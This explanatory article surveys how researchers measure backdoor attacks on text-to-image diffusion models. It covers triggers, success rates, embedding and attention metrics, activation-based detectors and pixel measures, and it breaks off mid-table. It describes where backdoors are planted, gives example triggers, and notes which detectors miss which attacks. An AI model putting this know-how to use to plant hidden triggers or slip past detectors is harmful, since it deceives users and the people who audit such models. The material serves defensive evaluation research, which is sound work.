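# Measuring the effectiveness of backdoor attacks on text-to-image models

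## What a backdoor changes in an image generator, and what there is to measure

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that activates only when the prompt contains a particular character, word or phrase, the trigger. The model then shifts its pictures toward a target the attacker chose beforehand. For every other prompt, it works as its users expect. Measuring how well a backdoor works means measuring that shift, which is difficult because even a model without a backdoor produces a different picture each time it starts afresh on the same prompt.

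In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) studied a fairly harmless backdoor. When a user asks for a cup of coffee, the model draws one with a Starbucks logo on it. The word "coffee" is the trigger and the logo is the target. A prompt about a bicycle is a clean prompt because it contains no trigger, and the model draws the bicycle as usual. The control is the clean model, which is the same generator without the backdoor. It also draws a branded cup occasionally, presumably because some of its training photographs show branded cups.

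### From prompt to picture

Much of the research on these backdoors uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator that follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides it into a text encoder, a denoising network and an image autoencoder, whose decoder produces the final picture.

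The text encoder first turns the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. The program then fills a small grid with random numbers, or noise. This grid, called a latent, is a compressed stand-in for an image. The denoising network estimates the noise in the grid, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, typically tens of times, until the grid encodes a coherent scene. Developers train the network by adding known noise to real images and penalising the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise they added. The prompt guides every round through cross-attention, which gives each region of the grid a set of weights over the prompt's tokens, so the region where a cup is forming can draw mostly on "cup". Finally, the decoder expands the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

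The program also amplifies the prompt's influence, by a method called guidance. At each step the network makes two predictions, and the program combines them:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(prompt) is the noise that the network predicts with the prompt, ε(∅) is its prediction with an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1, the empty-prompt prediction drops out of the sum. Above 1, guidance amplifies the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* and found that increasing guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. A trigger is part of the prompt, so guidance should amplify its effect too, and a success rate measured at one guidance scale may not hold at another.

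An attacker can plant a backdoor at several of these stages. In separate experiments, Vice and colleagues tampered with the tokenizer (which splits the prompt into tokens), the text encoder and the denoising network, and got branded pictures from all three.

*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes how newer generators differ from Stable Diffusion. Transformers have replaced the U-Net, the convolutional network that does the denoising, and larger language models have joined or replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which has room for only 77 tokens. *Lens* (2026) describes one of these newer generators, built by Microsoft and also called Lens, which uses a 20-billion-parameter language model as its text encoder. Another language module first rewrites the user's request into a more detailed prompt, which is now standard practice according to *Lens*. This rewriting complicates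 backdoor measurements because it could remove a trigger the user typed or add one they didn't. Backdoors also exist outside the diffusion family. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) studies them in autoregressive generators, which build an image as a sequence of tokens, each conditioned on the ones before. Measures that need only the finished picture apply to all these systems, but measures that rely on a model's internal parts have to change when those parts do.

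Pictures generated from the same prompt vary because the random numbers in the starting grid differ. A single whole number, the seed, determines those numbers, so running the same model again with the same prompt, settings and seed reproduces the picture. Changing the seed produces a different picture.

The seed has a surprisingly large effect on the image. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports an experiment with about 46 million images, generated from more than 22,000 prompts and 1,024 seeds by two models. Switching to another seed partway through denoising had no visible effect, because the starting noise had already determined the content. A classifier could identify the seed from the image alone, out of 1,024 possibilities, with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. Some seeds made Stable Diffusion 2.0 produce grey pictures regardless of the prompt, and some tended to put a border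 around the image. A researcher testing a backdoor whose target is black-and-white photography could easily mistake those grey pictures for a successful attack.

Seeds also affect whether the image matches the prompt. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), when prompts asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of one kind, one seed produced 14 correct images out of 16 and another produced only 3. A few images from a suspect model are therefore weak evidence unless the clean model has generated images from the same seeds.

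### Comparing a picture with a text

Many measures of backdoors rely on CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Given a batch of N pairs, the training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N mismatched ones. For an image vector v and a text vector c,

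cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A picture of a branded cup should then lie closer to the text "a coffee cup with a Starbucks logo" than to "a bicycle", and the two similarities put a number on how much closer.

Papers report the cosine similarity between images and captions on different scales. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports that these cosines generally run from about zero to 0.4, and multiplies them by 2.5 to spread them over a more familiar range. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that some papers report values around 0.75 and others around 0.3 for essentially the same quantity. Other papers multiply the cosine by 100. A similarity of 0.28 can thus appear as 0.28, 0.70 or 28.

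CLIP also sometimes misses the kind of change that some backdoors make, where one object is swapped for another. Hessel and colleagues tested it on photographs with two captions, one true and one with a single noun changed, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIP gave the true caption the higher score 87.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is respectable for a general-purpose tool, but an error rate of about one in eight is high if the effect to be measured is small.

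Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, which is also used to compute the score. An attacker may alter that encoder, so the score has to come from an unaltered copy of CLIP, as it did in the experiments of Vice and colleagues.

### Five kinds of target

Zhai and colleagues sorted targets by whether the backdoor changes some of the picture's pixels, an object in it or its style. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, extended this to five types. The table shows each type applied to the prompt "a cup of coffee on a desk".

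| Target type | What the triggered picture would show | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same preset picture of a cat, every time | A close match to that picture |
| Patch | Coffee on a desk, with a preset mark in one corner | The right mark in the right place, and the scene otherwise intact |
| Added object | Coffee on a desk, with a zebra behind it | The new object as well as everything the user asked for |
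| Replaced object | A glass of juice on a desk | The new object in place of the old one, and the desk still there |
| Added style | Coffee on a desk, in black and white | The style throughout, with the content unchanged |

The branded cup fits best under added objects, because the attack is meant to leave the coffee in the picture. Vice and colleagues stress that they wanted the logo to blend into an image the user would still accept.

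Unlike other backdoors, one that produces a fixed image ignores the rest of the prompt by design, so there is nothing to preserve, and the pictures lose their usual variety. *BlackMirror* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, applied a detector that measures how similar a model's pictures remain when the prompt varies. For a backdoor that produces a fixed picture of a cat, the average similarity was 0.94, compared with 0.82 for ordinary prompts. For one that turns dogs into cats, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.757 and 0.748. An object swap leaves the generator's normal variation in place, so the measurement has to detect the target object in pictures that still vary.

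The wording of the criterion matters most when a backdoor is meant to replace one object with another. *BlackMirror* counts a success when a model that can answer questions about images finds the target object in the picture. If the backdoor is meant to replace a dog with a cat, a picture containing both would pass that test, although nothing has been replaced. A stricter criterion would also require the dog to be absent.

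### What a success rate counts

Earlier research on backdoors dealt mostly with classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Success is easy to define for a classifier because a triggered photograph either is assigned to the attacker's category or is not. A generated picture has no single correct label to check. Zhai and colleagues observe that a generator's output also carries far more information that an attacker can tamper with, and *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) points to the randomness of denoising as another difference from classifiers. The logo on the cup may be crisp, smudged, or just a green disc in roughly the right place, so evaluators have to decide which of these results count as success.

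An attack can put its target in the image and still ruin the picture, for example by filling the frame with a logo. Lin and colleagues tested one object-replacing attack that put the target into 96.8 per cent of triggered images, as judged by the language model GPT-4o, but preserved only 5.5 per cent of the other details in the prompts. A second attack produced the target in only 61.1 per cent of images but kept 85.25 per cent of the details. The first attack looks much stronger on success rate alone, but a user would notice it much sooner.

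The standard summary is still the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (triggered images that the judge counts as showing the target) ÷ (all triggered images judged)

The judge may be a person, an image classifier, a captioning program, a threshold on CLIP similarity or a language model that accepts images. It is part of the definition, and changing it can greatly change the result. Vice and colleagues compared two judges in one experiment on Stable Diffusion. A classifier built on CLIP labelled 87.9 per cent of the images as branded, while captions from a captioning program mentioned the brand for only 39.4 per cent. Neither figure is the true rate, because the classifier had only three options (the ordinary object, the brand, or anything else) and a short caption can leave out a small logo that is plainly visible.

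Other studies measure success differently. *PEPPER* (2025) reports ASR as judged by CLIP and by GPT-4o. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) combines CLIP scores with human judgments of 100 images per model, with one annotator per image. The unit also varies. *PEPPER* counts images, whereas *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) defines ASR as a fraction of triggered prompts. The two measures are equal if each prompt yields one image. If each prompt is run with several seeds, researchers have to specify whether one branded cup in five images makes the prompt a success.

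### Four cells and three questions

Lucky seeds, a judge's errors, and logos that a clean model draws on its own can all confuse the results, so measuring a backdoor's effect requires a comparison. The full comparison tests each of two models on the same two kinds of prompt.

| | Clean prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Ordinary behaviour | What the words of the trigger do by themselves |
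| Backdoored model | Side effects of the backdoor | The backdoor at work |

Both cells of the right-hand column are needed to measure whether the target appears. The backdoored model's ASR means little without the base rate, which is the share of the clean model's images from the same prompts that the same judge counts as showing the target. Vice and colleagues report an ASR of 87.9 per cent, and the ratios they give for it imply a base rate of about one image in seven.

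Triggered prompts are also used to measure whether the image still shows what the rest of the prompt describes. The fair comparison is with the clean model's image, since clean models also sometimes leave out requested objects, such as a desk.

The left-hand column is enough to show whether the model behaves as before when there is no trigger. Lin and colleagues give both models the same clean prompts and the same seeds, so that each pair of pictures starts from identical noise, then measure how different the two pictures look. Any difference within a pair comes from the change to the model. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the test harder by including prompts that contain only part of the trigger and should not activate the backdoor.

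How well the four cells can be compared depends on the trigger. If the trigger is an odd character, a researcher can add it to a prompt or remove it, and the two columns differ only by that character. If it is an ordinary word, removing it also changes the scene the prompt describes, as when "coffee" is taken out of "a cup of coffee on a desk". The researcher then has to rely almost entirely on comparing the two models on the same triggered prompt.

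## Measures taken inside the model: text embeddings, attention and activations

A backdoor in the text encoder takes effect before denoising begins. It changes the prompt's embedding, which is the set of vectors that the encoder makes from the prompt and the rest of the generator works from. A researcher can therefore measure the change by running the encoder alone, without generating a picture. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) measured this change for backdoors in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The triggers were mostly characters such as the Cyrillic "о", which looks like the Latin letter but has a different code.

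They studied two kinds of backdoor. With a target-prompt backdoor, the encoder treats every triggered prompt as one fixed sentence, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing", so a triggered prompt for boats on a lake produces an image of Astley instead. An attribute backdoor keeps the user's prompt and adds an attribute to it, such as "black and white photo".

### Convergence on the target

The first measure shows whether a target-prompt backdoor makes different prompts alike. A prompt about a bicycle and a prompt about a cup of coffee normally have rather different embeddings. If the trigger turns both into the same sentence, their embeddings almost coincide. The z-score takes the average similarity between pairs of triggered prompts, subtracts the average similarity between the same pairs without the trigger, and divides the result by the variance of the similarities without the trigger:

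z = [mean cos(E′(v+t), E′(w+t)) − mean cos(E′(v), E′(w))] ÷ var cos(E′(v), E′(w))

Here E′ is the backdoored encoder, v and w are two different prompts, and v+t is prompt v with the trigger in it.

The z-score in *Rickrolling the Artist* divides by the variance, although a z-score normally divides by the standard deviation. The paper's text also describes the score as a distance "in terms of variance". Struppek and colleagues adapted the score from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), which compared pairs of images instead of pairs of prompts. Images with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for ordinary images, and Carlini and Terzis described the gap as five standard deviations.

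Suppose, for example, that clean pairs have a mean similarity of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that triggered pairs have a mean of 0.95. The gap is 0.65. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives 6.5, while dividing it by the variance, 0.01, gives 65. Only 6.5 is a number of standard deviations. The score also has a maximum, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Here the maximum is (1 − 0.30) ÷ 0.01 = 70, but it would be different for an encoder whose clean prompts were more or less spread out. Scores from different encoders or prompt sets are therefore hard to compare.

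A high z-score shows that triggered prompts converge, but they could be converging on the wrong thing. The second measure compares them with the intended target:

Sim_target = mean cos(E(y), E′(v+t))

where E is the clean encoder and y is the target text. The third measure leaves out the trigger and compares the two encoders on the same clean prompts:

Sim_clean = mean cos(E(v), E′(v))

Struppek and colleagues calculated all three on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Their appendix gives exact values for target-prompt backdoors of different strengths. Each row below, except the clean encoder's, is an average over five encoders with one backdoor each.

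| Encoder | z-score | Sim_target | Sim_clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.39 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor with a hundredth of the standard weight in training | 16.23 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Standard backdoor | 101.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Backdoor with a hundred times the standard weight | −118.71 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Backdoor trained with nothing to protect clean prompts | 524.93 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

In the first three rows, the z-score and the similarity to the target both rise as the backdoor gets stronger, and clean prompts hardly move, as one would hope. The last two rows show why the z-score should not be used alone. The encoder that scores 524.93, about five times the standard backdoor's score, is badly damaged. When Struppek and colleagues used it to classify photographs, accuracy was 2.21 per cent, compared with 69.82 per cent for the clean encoder. Its clean prompts have probably also bunched together,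 which makes the variance in the denominator very small. The negative score is no more informative, since it varied across the five encoders with a standard deviation of 388. Pictures from those encoders still matched the target text about as well as pictures from the standard ones.

The z-score does not apply to attribute backdoors, because their triggered prompts are not supposed to converge. If the attribute is black-and-white photography, triggered prompts for a bicycle and a cup of coffee should still produce a bicycle and a cup of coffee, both in black and white. The two embeddings should stay well apart, so a perfectly successful attack could have a low score. Sim_target still works if the target text is the user's own prompt with the attribute added. But the original prompt is already fairly similar to that target, so papers also need to report the clean encoder's value for comparison.

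Struppek and colleagues also varied the number of triggered training examples. The z-score improved up to about 3,200 examples and then levelled off, while the other measures did not change noticeably. Long, elaborate target prompts gave a much lower Sim_target than short ones, even though the images still followed the long prompts. A low Sim_target can therefore result from a complicated target prompt rather than a weak backdoor.

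They then planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger, and plotted the results. For target-prompt backdoors, the z-score fell as the number of backdoors grew. Sim_clean also fell, according to the text, but the plot's caption names Sim_target instead. For attribute backdoors, all the measures stayed about level. The triggers produced the intended pictures even with 32 target-prompt backdoors, so the falling z-score did not mean that the attack had stopped working.

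These measures do not show how much of the user's prompt is lost when embeddings converge. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this target-prompt backdoor was the object-replacing attack that preserved only 5.5 per cent of the other prompt details. If every triggered prompt has nearly the same embedding, little of what the user asked for can survive, so the convergence that raises the z-score also makes the attack conspicuous.

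Embedding measures also cannot detect a backdoor outside the text encoder. EvilEdit, another attack that Lin and colleagues tested, alters the cross-attention layers of the denoising network, not the text encoder. The suspect encoder is identical to the clean one, so Sim_clean is exactly 1 and the z-score is the same as a clean model's. Yet EvilEdit put its target into more than half of the triggered images. If the suspect encoder's embeddings do differ from the clean one's, that is good evidence that the backdoor is in the encoder, and it takes very little work to obtain.

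### Drift in prompts without a trigger

A Sim_clean of 0.98 suggests that the standard backdoor does almost no harm to ordinary prompts. Chen and Zhu (2026) argue in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* that this average is misleading. Few captions in a general collection mention black-and-white photography, so a backdoor could badly damage the encoder's handling of that style without changing the average much. In one of their examples, a generator with a backdoored encoder produced a cat in colour from the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", which contained no trigger.

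Their main measure, the semantic drift score, is

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x))

where the two terms are the clean and the backdoored encoder's embeddings of the prompt x. This is the same comparison as Sim_clean, subtracted from 1 and taken one prompt at a time. What is new is the choice of prompts. Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as a woman, a car and a lake, with six phrases close to the target, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". That gave 120 prompts near the target. Another 120 paired the same subjects with neutral phrases such as "portrait photo" and served as controls.

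They applied this to the attribute backdoor from *Rickrolling the Artist*. When the target was black-and-white photography, prompts near the target drifted 9.43 times as far on average as the controls. The ratio was 3.17 for a blurry style and only 1.50 for a dog, where the nearby prompts were about puppies and various breeds. The controls drifted only a little, so a large ratio need not mean that the picture changes visibly.

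Two further measures describe the shape of the drift. The first, local sensitivity, compares a prompt x₀ with close neighbours x₁ to x_M, such as the same prompt with "monochrome" in place of "grayscale":

g(x₀) = mean over i of |Δ(xᵢ) − Δ(x₀)| ÷ |f_clean(xᵢ) − f_clean(x₀)|

where Δ(x) is the backdoored embedding minus the clean one. A high value means that a small change of wording makes a large difference to the drift. The second measure is the share of this variation that lies along its two main directions. Both were higher for black-and-white prompts than for controls. Chen and Zhu conclude that the backdoor pushes a whole family of related prompts in a few shared directions, and they think styles are more vulnerable than objects because many different prompts share the same style.

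Chen and Zhu tested whether the drift affected the images by generating images from both models with the same seeds and using an unaltered CLIP to compare each image with its prompt. For the black-and-white backdoor, similarity fell by up to 0.10, or about a third, for prompts near the target and stayed about the same for the controls. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). For the dog backdoor, it was not (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu still see damage among the worst-affected dog prompts, but the evidence is weak. At the worst 5 per cent, similarity fell by 0.0261 for dog prompts and 0.0229 for controls. At the worst 1 per cent, it fell slightly more for the controls.

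The study makes a good case that clean-prompt tests should include prompts close to the target. The evidence that the damage is specific to backdoors is weaker. For comparison, Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on general captioned images, but they tested it on general prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on black-and-white photographs might also disturb black-and-white prompts. The drift also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Textual inversion learns a vector for a single new token and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged, and with this method the match between prompts and pictures barely changed in either group.

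### Attention maps that become alike

Cross-attention weights show what happens after the text encoder. At each denoising step, researchers can map a token's weights across the picture, and the map is normally brightest where the object the token names is forming. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *T2IShield* that a trigger can make all the tokens' maps look alike, which they called assimilation. They argue that this happens because the trigger has to suppress the other words to impose its own content.

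They averaged each token's map over 50 denoising steps and measured how far the maps differed from one another:

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

where L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the average map for token i, M̄ is the mean of all those maps, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at every point. A low F means that the maps are alike. Wang and colleagues classed a prompt as triggered if F was below 2.5.

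They tested this on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts, with two attacks. For the target-prompt backdoor from *Rickrolling the Artist*, the F1 score was 95.0 per cent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that get flagged. For VillanDiffusion, an attack that produces a fixed image, F1 was 78.0 per cent, and about a third of the flagged prompts were clean. A second measure, which uses the covariance between the maps, raised F1 on VillanDiffusion by 8.9 points but did slightly worse on the first attack.

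Both of these backdoors take over the whole picture. Lin and colleagues also looked for assimilation in other kinds of backdoor. They found it when VillanDiffusion produced a fixed image, but not with EvilEdit, which in their test replaced a dog with a cat. In EvilEdit's pictures, each word still had its own distinct map. The replacement had little effect on the rest of the scene, so the trigger could work without suppressing the other words. A subtler sign of the backdoor was that the map for "dog" highlighted the region where the cat was, and Lin and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for such mismatches.

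*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the *T2IShield* team, measured the failure by applying F to five attacks. The AUC column gives the chance, in per cent, that a random triggered prompt scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50 is guessing.

| Attack | What the backdoor does | F1 (%) | AUC (%) |
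|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Replaces the whole prompt | 96.94 | 99.98 |
| VillanDiffusion | Produces a fixed image | 80.00 | 88.91 |
| EvilEdit | Replaces an object | 7.75 | 57.06 |
| BadT2I | Produces a specific object | 22.22 | 59.86 |
| IBA | Uses sentence structure as the trigger | 0.71 | 94.12 |

EvilEdit and BadT2I have low values in both columns, so their attention maps look much like those of clean prompts. IBA's F1 is almost zero, but its AUC is 94.12, so F separates triggered from clean prompts well and the low F1 is due to a poorly placed threshold of 2.5. A reader who saw only the F1 would wrongly conclude that IBA leaves no trace in the attention maps.

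The same paper also proposes measuring how the maps change over time. It focuses on the marker that ends the prompt, because the marker's vector summarizes the whole text. In a triggered generation, the marker's map usually changes more slowly than the maps of the other tokens. The simpler version of the score subtracts the average change in the other maps from the change in the marker's map, then sums the differences over a few early steps. This raised the AUC for EvilEdit from 57.06 to 78.07. It also cut the time per prompt from 3.18 seconds to 0.32, because it needs only about five denoising steps instead of 50. For BadT2I, the AUC was still only 60.35.

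### Activations

Lin and colleagues also compared the activation norms of individual neurons, meaning the overall size of each neuron's output, for triggered and clean prompts. Earlier work on classifiers had found a few neurons that barely activate until the trigger appears. In a diffusion model that takes no text, Lin and colleagues similarly found that a small group of neurons stood out at the start of denoising. In Stable Diffusion with a text trigger, the differences were spread more evenly across neurons and grew as denoising went on. They show these results as heat maps of a few examples, which can help researchers decide where to look but do not measure how well an attack works.

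Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, turned activations into a score, in a method called NaviT2I. The program blanks out one content word at a time and records how much the activations change across the network's layers. It divides that by how much the text embedding changed, because removing an important word should have a large effect anyway:

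V_k = (change in activations without word k) ÷ (change in embedding without word k)

The prompt's score is the largest V_k divided by the average of the smaller ones. A high score means that one word disturbs the network far more than its meaning would explain.

This worked on backdoors that assimilation missed. For the attribute backdoor from *Rickrolling the Artist*, NaviT2I had an AUC of 99.8, while the attention measure F had 50.3. For EvilEdit, the figures were 85.5 and 51.2. NaviT2I uses only the first denoising step, repeated for each blanked word, and took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.4 for F. It also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer-based generator where the researchers could not apply *T2IShield*'s attention measures.

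The first step is used because of an experiment by Zhai and colleagues, who switched prompts partway through generation. The final picture followed whichever prompt came first, triggered or clean, even if that prompt was used for fewer steps. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the early steps determine whether the backdoor takes effect.

Even so, a high score does not show what is in the picture, because a trigger can disturb the network without producing a recognisable target. For the 2025 attention study, Wang and colleagues used CLIP and a second image-and-text model to discard triggered prompts whose pictures did not show the target. NaviT2I's evaluation filtered the prompts for two of its attacks in a similar way. The published detection rates therefore partly measure how well the detectors catch backdoors that had already worked, as judged from the images.

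In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on clean generations to predict how the attention, the latent and the predicted noise change from one step to the next. They then flagged prompts whose generations departed from these predictions. On BadT2I, attention alone classified 63.5 per cent of prompts correctly, the latent alone 59.5 per cent and the predicted noise alone 58.7 per cent, while all three together reached 99 per cent. The middle steps were the most useful for detection and the early steps the least. This need not contradict the prompt-switching experiment, because the early steps could settle the outcome while the deviation becomes easiest to detect later.

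Li and colleagues had earlier reported that *T2IShield* classified about 85 per cent of prompts correctly for both EvilEdit and BadT2I. But in Zhai and colleagues' tests, its two measures scored between 45 and 57 per cent on the same attacks, where guessing would give 50. The studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. The lower figures seem more credible, since *T2IShield*'s own designers also found its measures close to guessing on these two attacks.

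## Measures that compare the image with a target image or a target text

If a backdoor's target is a fixed image or a patch, the attacker has a file that shows exactly what the model should draw, and a researcher can compare a triggered picture with that file pixel by pixel. No such file exists for an object or a style, since many different pictures could show a cat, for example. For those targets, the researcher compares the picture with a sentence, usually using CLIP.

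### Pixel measures for fixed images and patches

The simplest pixel measure is mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of pixel i in the triggered picture and the target, and n is the number of pixels. If values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a perfect copy has an error of 0 and the largest possible error is 1. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) used this error to measure how accurately a backdoor reproduces a fixed image.

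Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two regions:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The μ terms are the mean pixel values, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two regions are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. Identical regions have an SSIM of 1, and regions with no pattern in common have an SSIM close to 0. Programs usually calculate SSIM in many small windows and average the results.

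The table compares four possible results with an example target patch of four pixels. The patch has white and black in the top row and black and white in the bottom row, so its values are 1, 0, 0, 1.

| Generated patch | Pixel values | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.93 |
| Copy with half the contrast | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.80 |
| Plain grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
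| Same chequered pattern, one pixel to the side | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Both measures rank the close copy first and the faded copy second, as they should. But both rank the shifted pattern last, below a grey square with no pattern. Most pictures are smoother than a chequerboard, so a one-pixel shift affects their scores less, but fine lines and lettering have much the same problem.

Lin and colleagues report mean squared errors between 0.0010 and 0.0950 for five attacks whose target is a picture of a cat. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 3 per cent of the brightness range in the best case and 31 per cent in the worst. Only the lowest error comes from a text-to-image model, attacked with the text version of VillanDiffusion and the trigger "latte coffee", so these figures cannot be used to rank attacks on such models. The other four generators take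 no prompt, their triggers are patterns mixed into the starting noise, and their images are only 32 by 32 pixels. When Lin and colleagues tried two of these attacks on faces of 256 by 256 pixels, the errors were 0.26 and 0.35. On the small images, with the same share of poisoned training data, both errors had been below 0.00001.

An average error also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An average of 0.02 could mean that every picture is slightly off, or that nine pictures in ten are exact copies of the target and the tenth, with an error of 0.2, shows something else. A user would notice a failure only in the second case, so it would be useful for papers to report the spread of the errors as well as the mean.

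To interpret either measure, a researcher also needs to know its value for pictures unrelated to the target. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports such a value for SSIM. The backdoor has two halves, one in the text encoder and one in the denoising network, and works only when a user combines them. With both halves, triggered pictures had an SSIM of 0.9477 or 0.9438 with the preset target, depending on the kind of trigger. With a clean text encoder and the same denoising network, the backdoor did not activate and the SSIM was 0.1105. An SSIM of about 0.1 therefore indicates failure for this target, and the two higher values are too close to show that either kind of trigger works better.

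When the target is a patch, evaluators must also decide where to calculate the error, because the attacker's file covers only part of the picture. Zhai and colleagues, whose attack Lin and colleagues call BadT2I, placed a patch of 128 by 128 pixels in the upper left corner and calculated the error only inside that square. Lin and colleagues found an error of 0.0087 for this attack and 0.2353 for another, BiBadDiff, which places its patch in the lower right corner. The gap is too large to be measurement noise, but a weak trigger explains only part of it. BiBadDiff had also damaged the generator as a whole. On clean prompts, the CLIP similarity between its pictures and their prompts was 13.87 on a scale of 100, compared with 25.64 for BadT2I.

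Because attacks place their patches in different corners, the error has to be measured in the right corner for each attack. A program that checked the upper left corner for BiBadDiff's patch would report a large error even if every patch were perfect. A patch drawn slightly too small also raises the error, though by less, because its edges don't line up with the target's. Some attacks instead add a faint pattern to the whole picture, after multiplying the pattern by a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.2, each pixel still mostly shows the scene, so the error against the original pattern is large even when the attack works as intended. A fairer reference would be the clean model's picture from the same seed with the weighted pattern added.

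The error can also be low when the target is missing. One of Zhai and colleagues' patches is a smiling face drawn in lines. Suppose that black lines cover 5 per cent of a white square. A blank white square would then have an error of only 0.05. Zhai and colleagues considered 0.068 a low error when they tested whether a model still produced a different patch, a detailed landscape, after 10,000 steps of further training. That may well be right for the landscape, but for the face it would be a higher error than a blank square's. Each target therefore needs its own comparison with the clean model's pictures. Small shifts affect learned measures such as LPIPS less, though researchers use these mainly to check clean prompts.

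### Targets described in words

When the target is an object or a style, the usual measure is the target CLIP score:

target score = cos(CLIP(triggered picture), CLIP(target text))

In one of Zhai and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella" with a trigger in front, and the backdoor turns dogs into cats. The target text is the same sentence with "cat" in place of "dog". Zhai and colleagues also compare the same triggered picture with the original sentence:

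source score = cos(CLIP(triggered picture), CLIP(original text))

They call this second measure the benign CLIP score, but Lin and colleagues use that name for the similarity between an image generated from a clean prompt and the prompt itself. A good attack has a low score by the first definition and a high one by the second, so confusing them leads to the wrong conclusion. The name "source score" avoids this problem.

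Detecting a replacement requires both the target score and the source score. If the cat has replaced the dog, the target score should rise and the source score should fall, relative to the clean model's images. If the image shows both animals, the target score may rise just as much, but the source score should hardly change. If both scores fall, the image probably shows neither animal clearly, which suggests that the trigger has damaged the image without producing the target.

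When a backdoor adds a style, a falling source score is ambiguous. A black-and-white photograph of a bicycle still shows a bicycle, so it should still match the original prompt fairly well. A large fall could mean that the style is strong or that the bicycle is missing.

### A floor and a ceiling

A target score of 0.25 means little by itself. The clean model's pictures of dogs in umbrellas already have some similarity to a sentence about a cat in an umbrella, because most of the words still apply. That similarity is the floor. The ceiling is the score that the clean model reaches when a user simply types the target text, since a backdoor can hardly be expected to draw a cat more convincingly than the generator does when asked for one. A measured score can then take its place between the two:

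position = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Struppek and colleagues calculated a ceiling by having clean Stable Diffusion generate 100 images from each of 35 target prompts. The average similarity between the images and their prompts, multiplied by 100, was 30.31. They then put one trigger into each of 100 ordinary captions and compared the resulting images with the target prompt. They do not name a floor, but a good substitute is their control experiment with encoders trained the same way except that the backdoor's weight was set to zero, so the trigger had nothing to activate. The table also shows where each score lies relative to this floor and the ceiling.

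| What produced the pictures | Target CLIP score (× 100) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts, no backdoor (floor) | 15.69 | 0% |
| Triggered prompts, backdoor at a hundredth of the standard weight | 18.99 | 23% |
| Triggered prompts, backdoor at a twentieth of the standard weight | 28.02 | 84% |
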